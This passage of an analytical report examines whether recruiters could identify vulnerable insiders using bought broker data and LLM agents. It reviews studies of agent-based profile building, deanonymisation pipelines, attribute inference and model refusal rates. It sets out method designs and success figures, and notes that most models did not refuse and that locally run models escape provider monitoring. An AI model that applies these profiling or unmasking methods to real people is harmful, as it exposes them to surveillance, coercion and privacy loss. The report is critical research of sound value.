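Five of the 12 brokers, including the three that sold, checked nothing beyond payment details. One of the three first asked to confirm the buyers' identity by telephone but dropped the request when they agreed to pay another way. Six others insisted on a call before any sale, partly to check the customer and partly to make a sales pitch. Two brokers objected that the team wasn't a verified company, and two wanted it to sign a confidentiality agreement. A careless buyer could therefore have met some resistance, but would have needed only one willing broker to get the data.

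The team paid $1,056.69 for the names and home addresses of 4,951 people listed as active-duty personnel in and around Washington, along with their income, net worth and credit rating. The same broker later sold the team net worth and credit ratings through its .asia domain without asking who was buying. Another broker refused to sell income or credit data through the .asia domain because it couldn't vet the company, but it did sell a field on interest in gambling.

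Health data were also available. One file covered 15,000 people and had tick-boxes for 15 conditions. About 86 percent had no box ticked, and the most common condition was allergies, which would be of little use to a recruiter. The broker that sold the credit ratings refused to supply health data on the armed forces.

The test may have made buying look slightly easier than it would be for a hostile intelligence service, because a seller who noticed the team's link to Duke might reasonably have been less wary. The team gave a Duke billing address, and its .asia website stated the university affiliation. The researchers have no evidence that any broker read the site, but one did ask about the address.

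A bigger problem is that the records may have been wrong. The researchers contacted nobody in the files, so they couldn't confirm individual entries, but they could compare the totals with official and survey figures. In the file of 4,951 people, 51 percent were women, compared with about 17 percent of the US military. The file also listed 72 percent as Republicans, while about 34 percent of servicemembers call themselves Republicans. Sherman and colleagues suggest that the broker may have drawn on one segment of the military rather than a random sample. Many of the people may also not have been serving, for example because the broker had confused them with a spouse at the same address.

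Other files had visible errors. One broker's list of active-duty personnel included employees of civilian agencies such as the Transportation Security Administration. In another broker's file, the number of children in a household sometimes did not match the list of their ages and sexes. The most specific promise of quality was 90 percent accuracy, from a broker that seemed to verify only email addresses. Advertisers can tolerate such mistakes because a misdirected leaflet costs very little, but a recruiter risks much more by approaching the wrong person.

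### Advertising data and people in financial trouble

Data about people also circulate through online advertising. When someone opens a web page or app, an automated auction often decides which advertisement to show. This process, called real-time bidding, sends information about the person to many companies that might bid. Advertisers can choose their audience by category, such as people with a certain job or interest.

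The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, examined tens of thousands of pages of this data for two reports, one on Europe and one on the United States. It found data for targeting military personnel, politicians, judges and utility managers (ICCL, 2023), as well as profiling of people's financial problems, mental health and other vulnerabilities. The group says Google and other firms send such data to companies in Russia and China, where national laws let security agencies obtain it.

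A category isn't a list of names, so a recruiter would still have to work out who was in it. ICCL's *America's hidden security crisis* (2023) argues that locations, timestamps and other identifiers make this relatively easy. Later reporting supports the argument for location data. In 2025, journalists used free samples from data brokers to trace the movements of high-ranking EU staff, as netzpolitik.org explains in *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*. But knowing where officials live and work doesn't show whether they are in debt. A recruiter would need further data to connect a person with a category such as financial trouble, and the category could still be wrong.

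In *The New Insider Threat*, Fox (2024), a researcher at West Point, asks whether an outsider could use commercial data to find insiders who might turn against their organisation. She reviewed studies of insiders who had done so and drew up a framework of personality traits, recent stresses and motives. She then searched a catalogue of 650,000 advertising categories from 93 brokers for possible proxies for these factors. She concluded that an outsider could compile a list of vulnerable people with inside access.

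Fox's evidence supports the narrower claim that brokers offer categories resembling the traits in the studies. A catalogue can't show whether the people in a category have the trait. The studies behind the framework also start mostly from known offenders, so they have the same limits as Herbig's. Fox cautions against treating mental illness as a sign of disloyalty.

### What a bought record leaves to find out

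A recruiter who cares about debt may therefore not need a language model to infer it from what someone has written, because a credit rating can cost a few cents. But the broker may have inferred some of its data too, and those inferences may be wrong. One file that the Duke team bought marked a few people as "Inferred Married" or "Inferred Single", and the seller explained that it calculated such labels from the number of data points available.

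Even a correct credit rating wouldn't establish a motive, and the person's employer may already know the rating. Fox describes a government programme that scans public records on people with clearances for signs such as bankruptcy and poor credit. If the programme works, a debt is less useful for blackmail, though the person may still want money.

The bought files also contained little information about who had access to anything valuable. The file with the most workplace detail named agencies and fields of work but had no financial data, while the files with credit ratings listed only general occupations. Yeo started from people's jobs, but someone who started from credit ratings would have thousands of people who might need money and little idea which of them knew anything valuable.

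An AI agent could conceivably help there by checking brokers' records against each person's career history. Sorting a spreadsheet by credit rating doesn't require AI. Neither the NATO team nor the Duke team tested an agent, and the Duke researchers never approached anyone in their files. None of this work identifies a recruit whom an intelligence service found through bought data. Its strongest finding is that in 2023 a stranger could buy sensitive facts about people whom brokers listed as soldiers, and that several sellers asked very little about why the buyer wanted them.

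### The law on selling personal data

At the time of the Duke purchases, the United States had no comprehensive privacy law to prevent them. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which took effect in June 2024, bars brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies that those countries control. Sensitive data includes health, income and membership of the armed forces. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, enforces the Act.

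The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect in April 2025, bars Americans from selling such data to a list of countries that then included Cuba and Venezuela. The rule generally applies to financial and health data only if it covers more than 10,000 people. The Duke files with credit ratings covered about 5,000 people each, but the rule sets no minimum for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government or military staff. Americans who sell to other foreign buyers must have them agree not to pass the data on to the listed countries.

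Both measures work only if the seller knows the buyer's true identity, which several brokers failed to establish in 2023. They also do little about a criminal group with no connection to a listed country, and nothing about files already sold. General privacy law has not closed the market either. The EU had such a law in force for years before journalists obtained the location data on its officials.

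The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a broader rule in December 2024. It would have brought brokers that sell income or credit data under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allows sales only for approved purposes such as deciding on a loan. The rule would have restricted American buyers as well as foreign ones, so it would have mattered more for a recruiter using an ordinary company as a front. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025. California's Delete Act of 2023 set up a single website where residents can ask registered brokers not to sell their information, which helps those who know about the site and use it.

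Early enforcement of the two federal measures was light. The Justice Department announced that, until July 2025, it would not prioritize civil cases against companies making a good-faith effort to comply. In February 2026 the FTC sent 13 brokers warning letters about the 2024 Act after finding that they offered information on whether people served in the armed forces. Nobody appears to have repeated the Duke purchases since the new rules took effect, although that would be the most direct way to learn whether brokers now check who is buying.

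## Experiments on compiling profiles and linking anonymous accounts

The records that the Duke researchers bought had names but little detail about people's work. An AI agent could help a recruiter collect the missing facts. It could also work out who owns an anonymous account, using the personal details that such accounts often post. Researchers have tested both tasks on real data, mostly about academics, programmers and heavy Reddit users, who are easier to study than defence engineers and probably easier to find.

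### Collecting facts about named people

Professors are among the easiest people to look up, and agents could already do it well in 2024. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues gave agents the names of ten leading universities and had them list the computer science professors, then find each one's email address, telephone number, office and web page. The study appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, but it used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024, so the exact scores are mostly of historical interest.

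Gemini refused the task. GPT-4o and Claude did best when they could open pages and follow links. With browsing, GPT-4o found 570 professors and Claude found 612. They got the right email address for about 95 percent of these people and the right office for about 90 percent. They were less accurate on telephone numbers, at 71 percent for GPT-4o and 62 percent for Claude.

It's less clear how many professors they missed. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Kim and colleagues put the total at 686, which would mean that GPT-4o found 83 percent. But the total must have been higher, because Claude correctly named 795 from memory alone. Claude also gave 589 wrong names in that test, so a recruiter using its list would have had to check every entry.

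The scoring was also generous. The researchers asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any of the five answers was right, which they could check because they already had the correct details. A recruiter who got five different telephone numbers would still have to work out which was right.

Collecting one person's details took about nine seconds and cost 2.2 cents with an agent that could search but not open pages. This agent was less accurate than the one that could browse, partly because the short extracts in search results often mixed up several professors. The browsing agent presumably cost more.

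The team also had agents list the students in 50 professors' research groups. GPT-4o with browsing scored 99 percent on both precision and recall, and Claude scored above 90 percent. The answer key was the list on each professor's website, so the task mainly tested whether an agent could find a page and read it. Students' contact details were harder to collect because many students hadn't published any.

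In a later phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, agents built comprehensive profiles of 88 percent of their targets. Together, these results suggest that an agent can cheaply collect job details that an employer or the person has put online. Those details would help a recruiter judge what the person has access to. But they may be harder to find for staff at a weapons laboratory, which has good reason to keep its staff list private, than for professors, whom universities want people to find.

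### Building a profile from someone's posts

Posts can reveal much more than a staff page, but the clues may be scattered across hundreds of comments. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler, a system that gathers them using four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Strategist decides what to do next. The Retriever downloads posts in batches of ten. The Extractor lists the personal facts that the posts suggest, with the evidence for each and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The Summarizer adds these to the profile and removes duplicates and contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left. In one example, the system found a clue to a man's height in his worry about fitting into a small sports car.

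Du and colleagues ran the system on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments over five months of 2024. Using GPT-4, it produced an average of 86 facts per person. Fewer than 5 percent of users had disclosed an explicit identifier, but many had revealed their location, occupation or education. More than half the facts were sensitive ones that didn't readily identify anyone, such as health conditions and family troubles.

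Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 facts and agreed with every one that had a confidence score of 4 or 5, which was 98 percent of the sample. They didn't know who the users were, so they could judge only whether a fact followed from the posts. If a user had lied about his salary, the system and both researchers would have made the same mistake.

A test on Twitter came closer to checking whether the inferred facts were true. It covered 100 celebrities with the most-followed individual accounts, 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students, after software had masked names, places and organisations in their tweets. GPT-4's inferences were right 86 percent of the time for the celebrities, 88 percent for the researchers and 90 percent for the students. GPT-5 scored 89, 90 and 91 percent. Another copy of GPT-4 judged the facts about the celebrities using its stored knowledge of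 them. The authors checked the facts about the other two groups against homepages and professional profiles.

The figure for students is the most useful one because most had only a few hundred followers and their homepages provided an independent check. It covers only the facts that the system put forward, so it doesn't show how much the system missed. Homepages are also a poor check on what a recruiter would most want to know, such as whether a student is short of money.

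The comparison of AutoProfiler with other methods used SynthPAI, a set of 300 invented people whose comments were written by language models. It covered eight attributes: age, education, income, location, occupation, place of birth, relationship status and sex. With GPT-5, AutoProfiler got the occupation right 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent when the same model received all of a person's comments in a single prompt. For income, the figures were 78.9 and 68.4 percent. A commercial tool that detects personal details was right 40.7 percent of the time for occupation and 26.2 percent for income. But real people write longer and messier posts than the invented ones, and text written by language models may be easier for other models to interpret.

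Dividing the work among agents seems to have helped more than using a newer model. When asked to name the celebrities from their profiles, GPT-4 succeeded 72 percent of the time with the Extractor alone and 92 percent with all four agents. GPT-5's success rate rose from 75 to 95 percent. So a recruiter with an older model and a well-organised system could have done better than one who pasted posts into a newer chatbot. The celebrity test is weak evidence of how well the models can identify ordinary people, though, because they only had to consider famous people.

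Profiling a Twitter user with GPT-4 cost about 59 cents and took 30 seconds. The researchers estimate that the same work would take a person an hour and cost $30. The comparison is rough because they did the human work themselves, but the system would be far cheaper even if the estimate were well off.

### From an anonymous account to a name, and back

Researchers were linking accounts before language models existed. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Their method needed data already arranged as ratings and dates, and forum posts aren't arranged that way. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) repeats a version of the test with agents running GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Each agent received a distorted sample of one user's ratings and had to find that user among 1,000. With only general instructions,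 the agents could reproduce the hand-built method, especially when they had little data.

The largest experiments on ordinary text come from Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They gave an agent a summary of what someone had written and had it search the web for the writer's name. The Hacker News and Reddit tests used people whose identities the researchers already knew, and a model first removed names, usernames and links from the summaries. The agent could decline to answer. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

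| People the agent tried to name | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Hacker News, a technology forum | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 |
| Scientists in partly redacted interviews | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 |
| Reddit users discussing software careers | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 |

The percentages in the table are recall. For Hacker News, the agent gave 251 names and 226 were right, a precision of 90 percent. An agent that answers only when it is very confident will make fewer mistakes but also find fewer people, so recall means little without precision. "Recall at 90 percent precision" is the share of people a method finds when its confidence threshold is set so that 90 percent of its guesses are right.

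Lermen and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with 987 named people on LinkedIn and looking for each one's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. This would probably be more useful to a recruiter, because someone like Dickson Yeo, who started from people's jobs, could have used it to look for their troubles before contacting them.

For this test, the researchers replaced the freely searching agent with a fixed sequence of steps. Language models summarised each account, software shortlisted the 100 most similar accounts, one model chose among them, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score. At 90 percent precision, the method found 54 percent of people, compared with 0.1 percent for an adapted version of the Netflix method. At 99 percent precision, it found 45 percent in the main test but 33 percent in a separate test of how pool size affects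 the results, so that figure is less settled.

### Larger pools and missing people

Finding an account gets harder as the number of possible accounts grows, though more slowly than one might expect. These are the results of the LinkedIn test at 90 percent precision:

| Accounts in the pool | Recall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 89,000 | 55% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45% |
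| 100 million (projected) | 27% |

The projections come from a straight line fitted to the measured results, recall = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(pool size). Each tenfold increase in pool size lowers recall by about nine percentage points. The figure for one million accounts is a moderate extrapolation. The figure for 100 million assumes a pool more than a thousand times larger than any tested, and nobody knows whether the linear trend holds that far.

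These tests also made the task easier by ensuring that everyone had an account to find. Many engineers have never posted on Hacker News, and a method that names an account for them anyway will be wrong every time. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

Precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have an account in the pool. R is the share of those people whom the method matches correctly, and W is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of people without an account whom it matches to one anyway. Suppose R is 50 percent, W is 5 percent and F is 1 percent. If everyone has an account, precision is 91 percent. If only one person in 100 has one, precision falls to about 32 percent.

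The researchers estimated these rates by splitting Reddit users' comment histories into earlier and later halves, with a year's gap between them, and treating the halves as separate accounts. They report that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method could find 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. The data can't really support this result, which would be impressive for a search of a large population, because the test included only about 5,000 people without a match. At odds of one in 10,000, a single false guess among them would have pulled precision below 5 percent, so the result depends on there having been none. Even with no errors in 5,000 attempts, the true error rate could be as high as 0.06 percent, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of the guesses would be right.

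### People who leave fewer traces

Almost everyone in the linking tests was probably easier to find than average. The Hacker News users had put links to LinkedIn in their own profiles, so they can't have cared much about anonymity. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. They think the rate of false guesses should carry over to other people, because a careful method can always return no answer. That is plausible, but the agent's precision for the Reddit academics was only 72 percent, though this is based on just 18 guesses.

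The test on interviewed scientists was more realistic because the researchers didn't know the scientists' identities beforehand. The agent matched descriptions of their work to published papers, and the researchers checked the matches by hand, so the count of nine is uncertain. Most office workers have no publications to match. The Reddit users discussing careers were closer to ordinary employees, and the agent declined to name 26 of the 36, probably because many wrote about software in general without mentioning an employer or a project. Lermen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which models often identified people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions.

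People who write more are much easier to identify. In another test, the researchers linked Reddit users' comments in a large film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90 percent precision, they found 3 percent of users who had discussed one film in both places, and 48 percent of those who had discussed ten or more. Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they searched LinkedIn by hand for people who fitted AutoProfiler's profiles. Reddit users with fewer than 300 comments had 88 possible matches on average, while those with more than 800 had ten. Each group had only five users, so these averages could easily differ in a larger sample.

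Kim and colleagues also found a gap between academics and other people. They gave agents the email addresses of 60 volunteers, who then judged the messages that the agents wrote about them. For each group's worst type of message, 11 of the 27 non-academics and 4 of the 33 researchers said that none of the information matched them. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may search better, but they would still be limited to facts that are online.

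The most interesting posts may be the hardest to link. Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who revealed sensitive matters tended to give away fewer identifying details. Part of this pattern comes from averaging scores over each person's facts, because a larger share of sensitive facts leaves a smaller share of identifying ones. Still, it makes sense that someone describing his debts would be more careful about naming his employer. Soldiers and officials with access to secrets have further reasons to be careful, so the Hacker News results are probably closer to an upper limit on how easily they can be linked.

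### Wrong people and old facts

An agent that starts from a name may confuse two people who share it. Kim and colleagues largely avoided this problem by studying professors at known universities, where the employer helps to tell namesakes apart. A recruiter looking for the social media accounts of someone with a common name would have less information to distinguish them. The published error rates combine confusion between namesakes with other mistakes, so they don't show how large the problem is.

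Different people can also have similar profiles. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users who seemed most identifiable and searched LinkedIn for people who shared details such as their location and occupation. They found two to five candidates for nine of the users and one for the tenth. That candidate's age and language also fitted, but nobody confirmed the identity. The researchers say their results understate the risk because some users may have no LinkedIn profile. But when a user has no profile, the only candidate found may be a stranger with a similar career.

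Information can also be out of date. A telephone number can change within months, and a LinkedIn profile may list a job that its owner has left. A recruiter might then approach someone who no longer has access to anything useful. Facts that last for years, such as a degree or a home town, are better for linking accounts but less useful for judging whether a person is in debt or angry at work now.

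When Du and colleagues replaced 10 percent of each invented person's comments with someone else's, accuracy fell only slightly. Linking the wrong account would do much more damage, because the recruiter would attribute a stranger's debts and grudges to the engineer. Even at 90 percent precision, one in ten matches would be wrong.

### Refusals and rewritten posts

Few of the models refused to help. Gemini 1.5 Flash wouldn't collect professors' details at all, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Kim and colleagues don't give a refusal rate for individual requests. Du and colleagues counted how many of AutoProfiler's requests the models flagged as unsafe, though a flagged request could still get an answer. Gemini 1.5 flagged 8.4 percent, Claude 3 flagged 2.3 percent, and GPT-4, GPT-5, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 flagged none.

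In the Reddit experiment by Lermen and colleagues, a model refused to summarise 83 users because their comments contained inappropriate material, not because of what the researchers were doing. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect this kind of misuse, since summarising and ranking text are common requests. Providers also can't monitor a model that someone runs on their own computers, as Du and colleagues did with Llama-3.

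People could instead try to remove the clues from what they write. Du and colleagues tested the simplest version, software that masks names, places, organisations and numbers. It reduced GPT-4's success at identifying celebrities from 98 to 92 percent, and GPT-5's from 100 to 95 percent. The software missed about a tenth of the organisation names in a sample, which may explain some of the remaining success. Celebrities are also hard to disguise, so masking might protect an obscure person better. Du and colleagues didn't measure how much less useful or readable masking made the tweets, but they argue that people wouldn't want to post text in that state.

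A language model could rewrite a post more thoroughly, replacing identifying details with vaguer ones. Lermen and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can do this while keeping the text useful, and other research showing that some clues survive, but they didn't test rewriting as a defence. Their Hacker News experiment does show that light editing isn't enough. A model had removed the direct identifiers from the summaries, but the researchers deliberately left in institutions, locations and interests, and the agent still named two-thirds of the people. Removing those details as well would probably protect people better, but someone asking for advice about a problem at work often has to describe the work.

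## Experiments on inferring debt, grievance and belief from what people write

Once a recruiter has matched an account to a name, they still have to learn something about the person's motives from the posts. Dickson Yeo learned about his recruits' troubles by talking to them. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to infer private facts from what people do online, but mostly facts such as income or party preference, which are easier to check than debt, resentment or sympathy with a foreign power.

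### From Facebook likes to Reddit comments

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), an influential early study, used the Facebook pages that 58,466 American volunteers had liked rather than text. It reduced about 56,000 different likes to 100 underlying patterns and used these to predict what the volunteers had stated in their profiles or in questionnaires. Facebook showed likes publicly by default at the time.

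Given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the model could tell which was which 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A recruiter searching a population doesn't get people in such pairs, so the figure doesn't show how many people the model would label correctly.

The model was much worse at predicting states of mind. Its predictions of people's satisfaction with life correlated with their questionnaire scores at only r = 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of placing someone on the correct side of the average is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 55 percent, barely better than a coin toss. Kosinski and colleagues think mood affects the questionnaire, while likes build up over a long time and may reflect only long-term happiness. A recruiter would probably care about mood too, since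 someone may be most willing to act on a grievance while it is fresh.

The 2013 method needed thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew. Language models don't need such examples, because they have learned from their training text how different kinds of people tend to write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5 percent of the time overall, 86 percent for location, 72 percent for occupation and 62.5 percent for income. The researchers estimate that the models worked 240 times faster than human readers and at a hundredth of the cost.

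No Reddit user had confirmed these facts. The researchers read the profiles and recorded what they believed to be true, sometimes with help from a search engine, and the main test used only the labels they were fairly sure of. So the 85.5 percent measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on the clearer cases.

The income result is especially weak. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, yet could confidently label the income of only 40 of the 520 users. With so few labels, the 62.5 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The main test also compares the models with human readers rather than with a simple rule, such as always guessing the most common income.

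Staab and colleagues also tested something closer to what Yeo did, a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the other party's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed right 59 percent of the time. The researchers thought it unethical to try this on real people, so the result doesn't show how people would react. People might also let slip their home town much more readily than their debts.

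### Newer systems and the shortage of real data

Researchers have since built more elaborate systems, but *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a lack of real-world datasets for this kind of inference. Many studies therefore test their systems on invented users, whose incomes and jobs are already known.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems running on GPT-4o. The simplest put a user's whole history into one prompt, as Staab and colleagues had done. The second, AutoProfiler, used four agents. The third, the paper's own GraphProfiler, first organised the posts into a network of linked facts. On invented users, the three scored between 86.7 and 88.7 percent, with the simplest slightly ahead.

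The team also tested the three systems on 208 real Reddit users, but only for age and sex, which the users had stated in tags beside their names. The simplest system scored 92 percent, GraphProfiler 85 percent and AutoProfiler 57 percent. AutoProfiler lost many points because it failed to finish for 64 users, mostly those with long histories. Even among users all three systems could handle, AutoProfiler scored 82 percent and the simplest system scored 95 percent.

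This is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that dividing the work among agents helped a great deal. The two teams ran separate tests with partly different models, so it isn't clear which result would hold more widely. A recruiter may gain little from a complicated system when a model can read someone's whole history at once.

One practical advantage of GraphProfiler is that it cites the posts behind each guess. For the real users, these were typically about 3 percent of what the person had written. A model given only the cited posts inferred the attribute correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent when given the same number of random posts. Khan and colleagues want to help people find and rewrite their most revealing posts, but an intelligence officer could use the same citations to check a guess before acting on it.

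A recruiter would also need more specific answers than many tests require. Knowing that someone is an engineer is of little use to a recruiter who needs an engineer working on a particular radar. In a test described in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), four models read 50 tweets per user and guessed the person's occupation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about equally well with broad categories, but both got worse with finer ones.

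### Money: income, debt and gambling

Posts contain information about income, but much of it is easier to get elsewhere. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, asked 2,623 American Facebook users what they had earned in the past year and tried to predict it from their likes and status updates. The predictions correlated with reported income at r = 0.43, enough to place about 64 percent of people on the correct side of the average.

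A model that used only people's age, sex, ethnicity, education, industry and the typical income in their postcode did almost exactly as well, at r = 0.42. Combining this information with the posts raised the correlation to 0.48, which puts about 66 percent of people on the correct side. A recruiter with someone's CV already has much of the same background information, so reading years of posts would add fairly little.

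Matz and colleagues also dropped 1,580 people who had liked or written too little to analyse. That group might include many of the people a recruiter would most want.

In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Chen, Tag and colleagues used a language model but found even less about income. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of the advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers had seen on Facebook, and checked its guesses against a questionnaire. It picked the correct income bracket out of 12 for 9.1 percent of people. Always picking the most common bracket in the Australian census would have been right for 9.25 percent. The model's guesses were slightly closer on average, missing by 2.7 brackets rather than 3.1.

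Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In a smaller test on 100 browsing sessions, GPT-5 chose the right income bracket 11 times, and six human judges averaged 8.5. The advertisements a person sees may reveal less about their income than their own writing does. They also aren't open data, since an outsider would need access to the person's Facebook feed to see them.

None of this measures debt, and salary is a poor guide to it. A well-paid official, for example, can owe more than he could ever repay. A purchased credit rating would probably be a better guide.

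Gambling is closer to the kind of trouble a recruiter might look for, and researchers have tried to detect it early so that people can get help. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2023* (Mármol-Romero, Plaza-del-Arco and Montejo-Ráez, 2023) describes an entry in a competition that used posts from 2,174 people, 103 of whom the organisers had classed as showing signs of gambling addiction. The team's most precise system found all 103 but also flagged about 700 other people. This means 12.6 percent of the people it flagged were in the gambling group, compared with 4.7 percent if it had flagged everyone.

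The system also ranked people by risk, and the ten it ranked highest were all among the 103. This accuracy at the top of the list matters more to a recruiter than the 700 false alarms, because a recruiter, unlike a health service trying to reach everyone who needs help, may need only a few names and can ignore the rest.

The task becomes much harder when everyone in the group gambles. In a Spanish-language competition, systems had to separate gamblers at high risk of a disorder from those at low risk, using posts from Telegram and the streaming site Twitch. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2025) describes the winner among 38 entries. The same team's most accurate system, which came second overall, classified about 93 of the 160 people correctly, compared with the 83 it would have got right by calling everyone high-risk.

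Even the official labels in that competition were opinions, because the organisers had based them on people's posts. Thompson and Errecalde read the posts and found no clear pattern that separated the two groups. The posts averaged about seven words, so they contained very little evidence.

The two competitions differed in language and platform as well as task, so the comparison between them is rough. It does fit the sensible explanation that software can find people who talk about gambling but struggles to tell which of them are being ruined by it. Both teams used smaller, older language models than those behind today's chatbots. A current model might do better, though it couldn't recover facts that people never posted.

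### Grievance and personality

Resentment is harder to study than income. People can look up what they earned last year, but someone who hates his employer may not admit it in a survey and may feel differently a month later. Researchers usually can't question the owner of an anonymous account at all.

Ma (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict which employees will leave their jobs. Leaving is at least related to dissatisfaction. The paper reports a precision of 91 percent and a recall of 94 percent, better than conventional methods. But the work is meant for employers, who know far more about their staff than a stranger could learn from public posts.

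Leaving a job is also a poor measure of resentment. Many people leave for better pay or because their family is moving. The most useful person to a recruiter may be a resentful employee who stays, because he keeps his access. A model that predicts departures would group him with his contented colleagues.

The life satisfaction scores in the Facebook study did come from the people themselves, and the model could hardly predict them. But someone can be satisfied with their life and still resent their employer, so that result is also weak evidence about grievance. Neither study is good evidence that a model could find resentful employees from open data. A better test would compare people's public posts with confidential answers about their jobs, ideally in more than one country.

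A model can easily detect an open complaint about a manager, but it can't easily distinguish a lasting grudge from brief annoyance. Some people who complain loudly online may be less resentful than colleagues who say nothing.

Personality is a better guide to whether someone is suited to spying than to whether they have a motive. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues of studies that predicted personality from social media. The correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. The correlation was 0.35 for conscientiousness, which a recruiter might want in someone who has to keep secret appointments. At that level, predictions would place about 61 percent of people on the correct side of the average.

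The predictions are weak partly because the questionnaires are imprecise. In the Facebook study, predictions of openness to experience from likes reached a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.50 between two tests of the same person. The model was nearly as informative as the short test, but the test wasn't very informative. Neither would help much in predicting how someone would cope with years of deceiving his colleagues.

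### Political belief

Language models have done better with political leaning. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on Debate.org and Reddit. The 3,511 Debate.org users had stated their party. For Reddit, the researchers chose about 2,000 people whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and assumed that they shared the forum's politics. Five people checked a sample of these users, and their majority verdict matched the assumed label 92 percent of the time.

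The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each party, then averages the two scores. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method and text | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Best older classifier, one text at a time | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, one text at a time | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, a person's non-political texts combined | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, a person's political texts combined | 0.75 | 0.83 |

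On single texts, GPT-4o was only slightly better than the older classifiers, but unlike them it didn't need labelled examples to learn from. Most of the improvement on Reddit came from combining the model's guesses about each person and keeping the most confident ones. Posts on subjects other than politics still revealed a good deal, and the results held up when stricter filters were used to remove political content from them.

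The Reddit scores are probably higher than a recruiter would get in practice. The people in the test were popular in partisan forums, so their politics may have been unusually obvious. The test also left out independents and people who rarely think about politics, and it included almost equal numbers from each side.

There is less evidence from other countries. In the Australian advertising study, the best version of Gemini picked the right one of five party options for 41.6 percent of people. Chen and colleagues compare this with about 20 percent for random guesses weighted by national party support. But the volunteers were not politically representative. Only 3 percent chose the most common option nationally, so the other four options averaged about 24 percent each. Always guessing the volunteers' most common choice would therefore have been right at least 24 percent of the time, and perhaps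 much more often.

That study also used advertisements rather than posts, so it can't show whether the method that worked on American Reddit users would work on Australians. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on posts from both countries. American politics may be unusually easy for these models because it has two main parties and a vast amount of English text has been written about them.

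Supporting a party is also very different from sympathising with a foreign power or an extremist group. Such sympathisers are much rarer than Republicans or Democrats, and those with government jobs have strong reasons to hide their views. None of these experiments tested whether a model could find them.

### Whether a motive predicts an action

Even a model that could identify every official in serious debt would produce a list of people who would mostly refuse to spy, and studies of caught spies can't show what share would agree. The list's value to a recruiter also depends on how much more likely people in debt are to agree than everyone else. It would be useless if they were no more likely, but a real help if they were ten times as likely, even though nearly everyone on it might still refuse because willing people are so rare. None of these experiments measured that difference, for debt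 or for any other motive.

Some of the research tries to predict what people do rather than their traits. Kosinski and colleagues predicted whether volunteers said that they smoked, drank or took drugs, and scored between 65 and 73 percent on the same paired measure they used for political party. Ma's model predicts resignations. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) deals with loan defaults, which a lender's records can confirm. These outcomes are more concrete than a personality score.

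But nobody had asked these people to do anything. People may have no choice about defaulting on a loan, whereas they can refuse a stranger who asks for secrets, or call the police. Their answer may also depend on who asks and how, which nobody can learn in advance from their financial records.

The gap between motive and action is probably smaller for disposable operatives. A young man who is short of money might agree to photograph a railway for a fee, even if he would never knowingly work for a foreign intelligence service. In such cases, signs of money trouble in someone's posts might predict fairly well whether they would agree, though advertising would probably be an easier way to find willing people.

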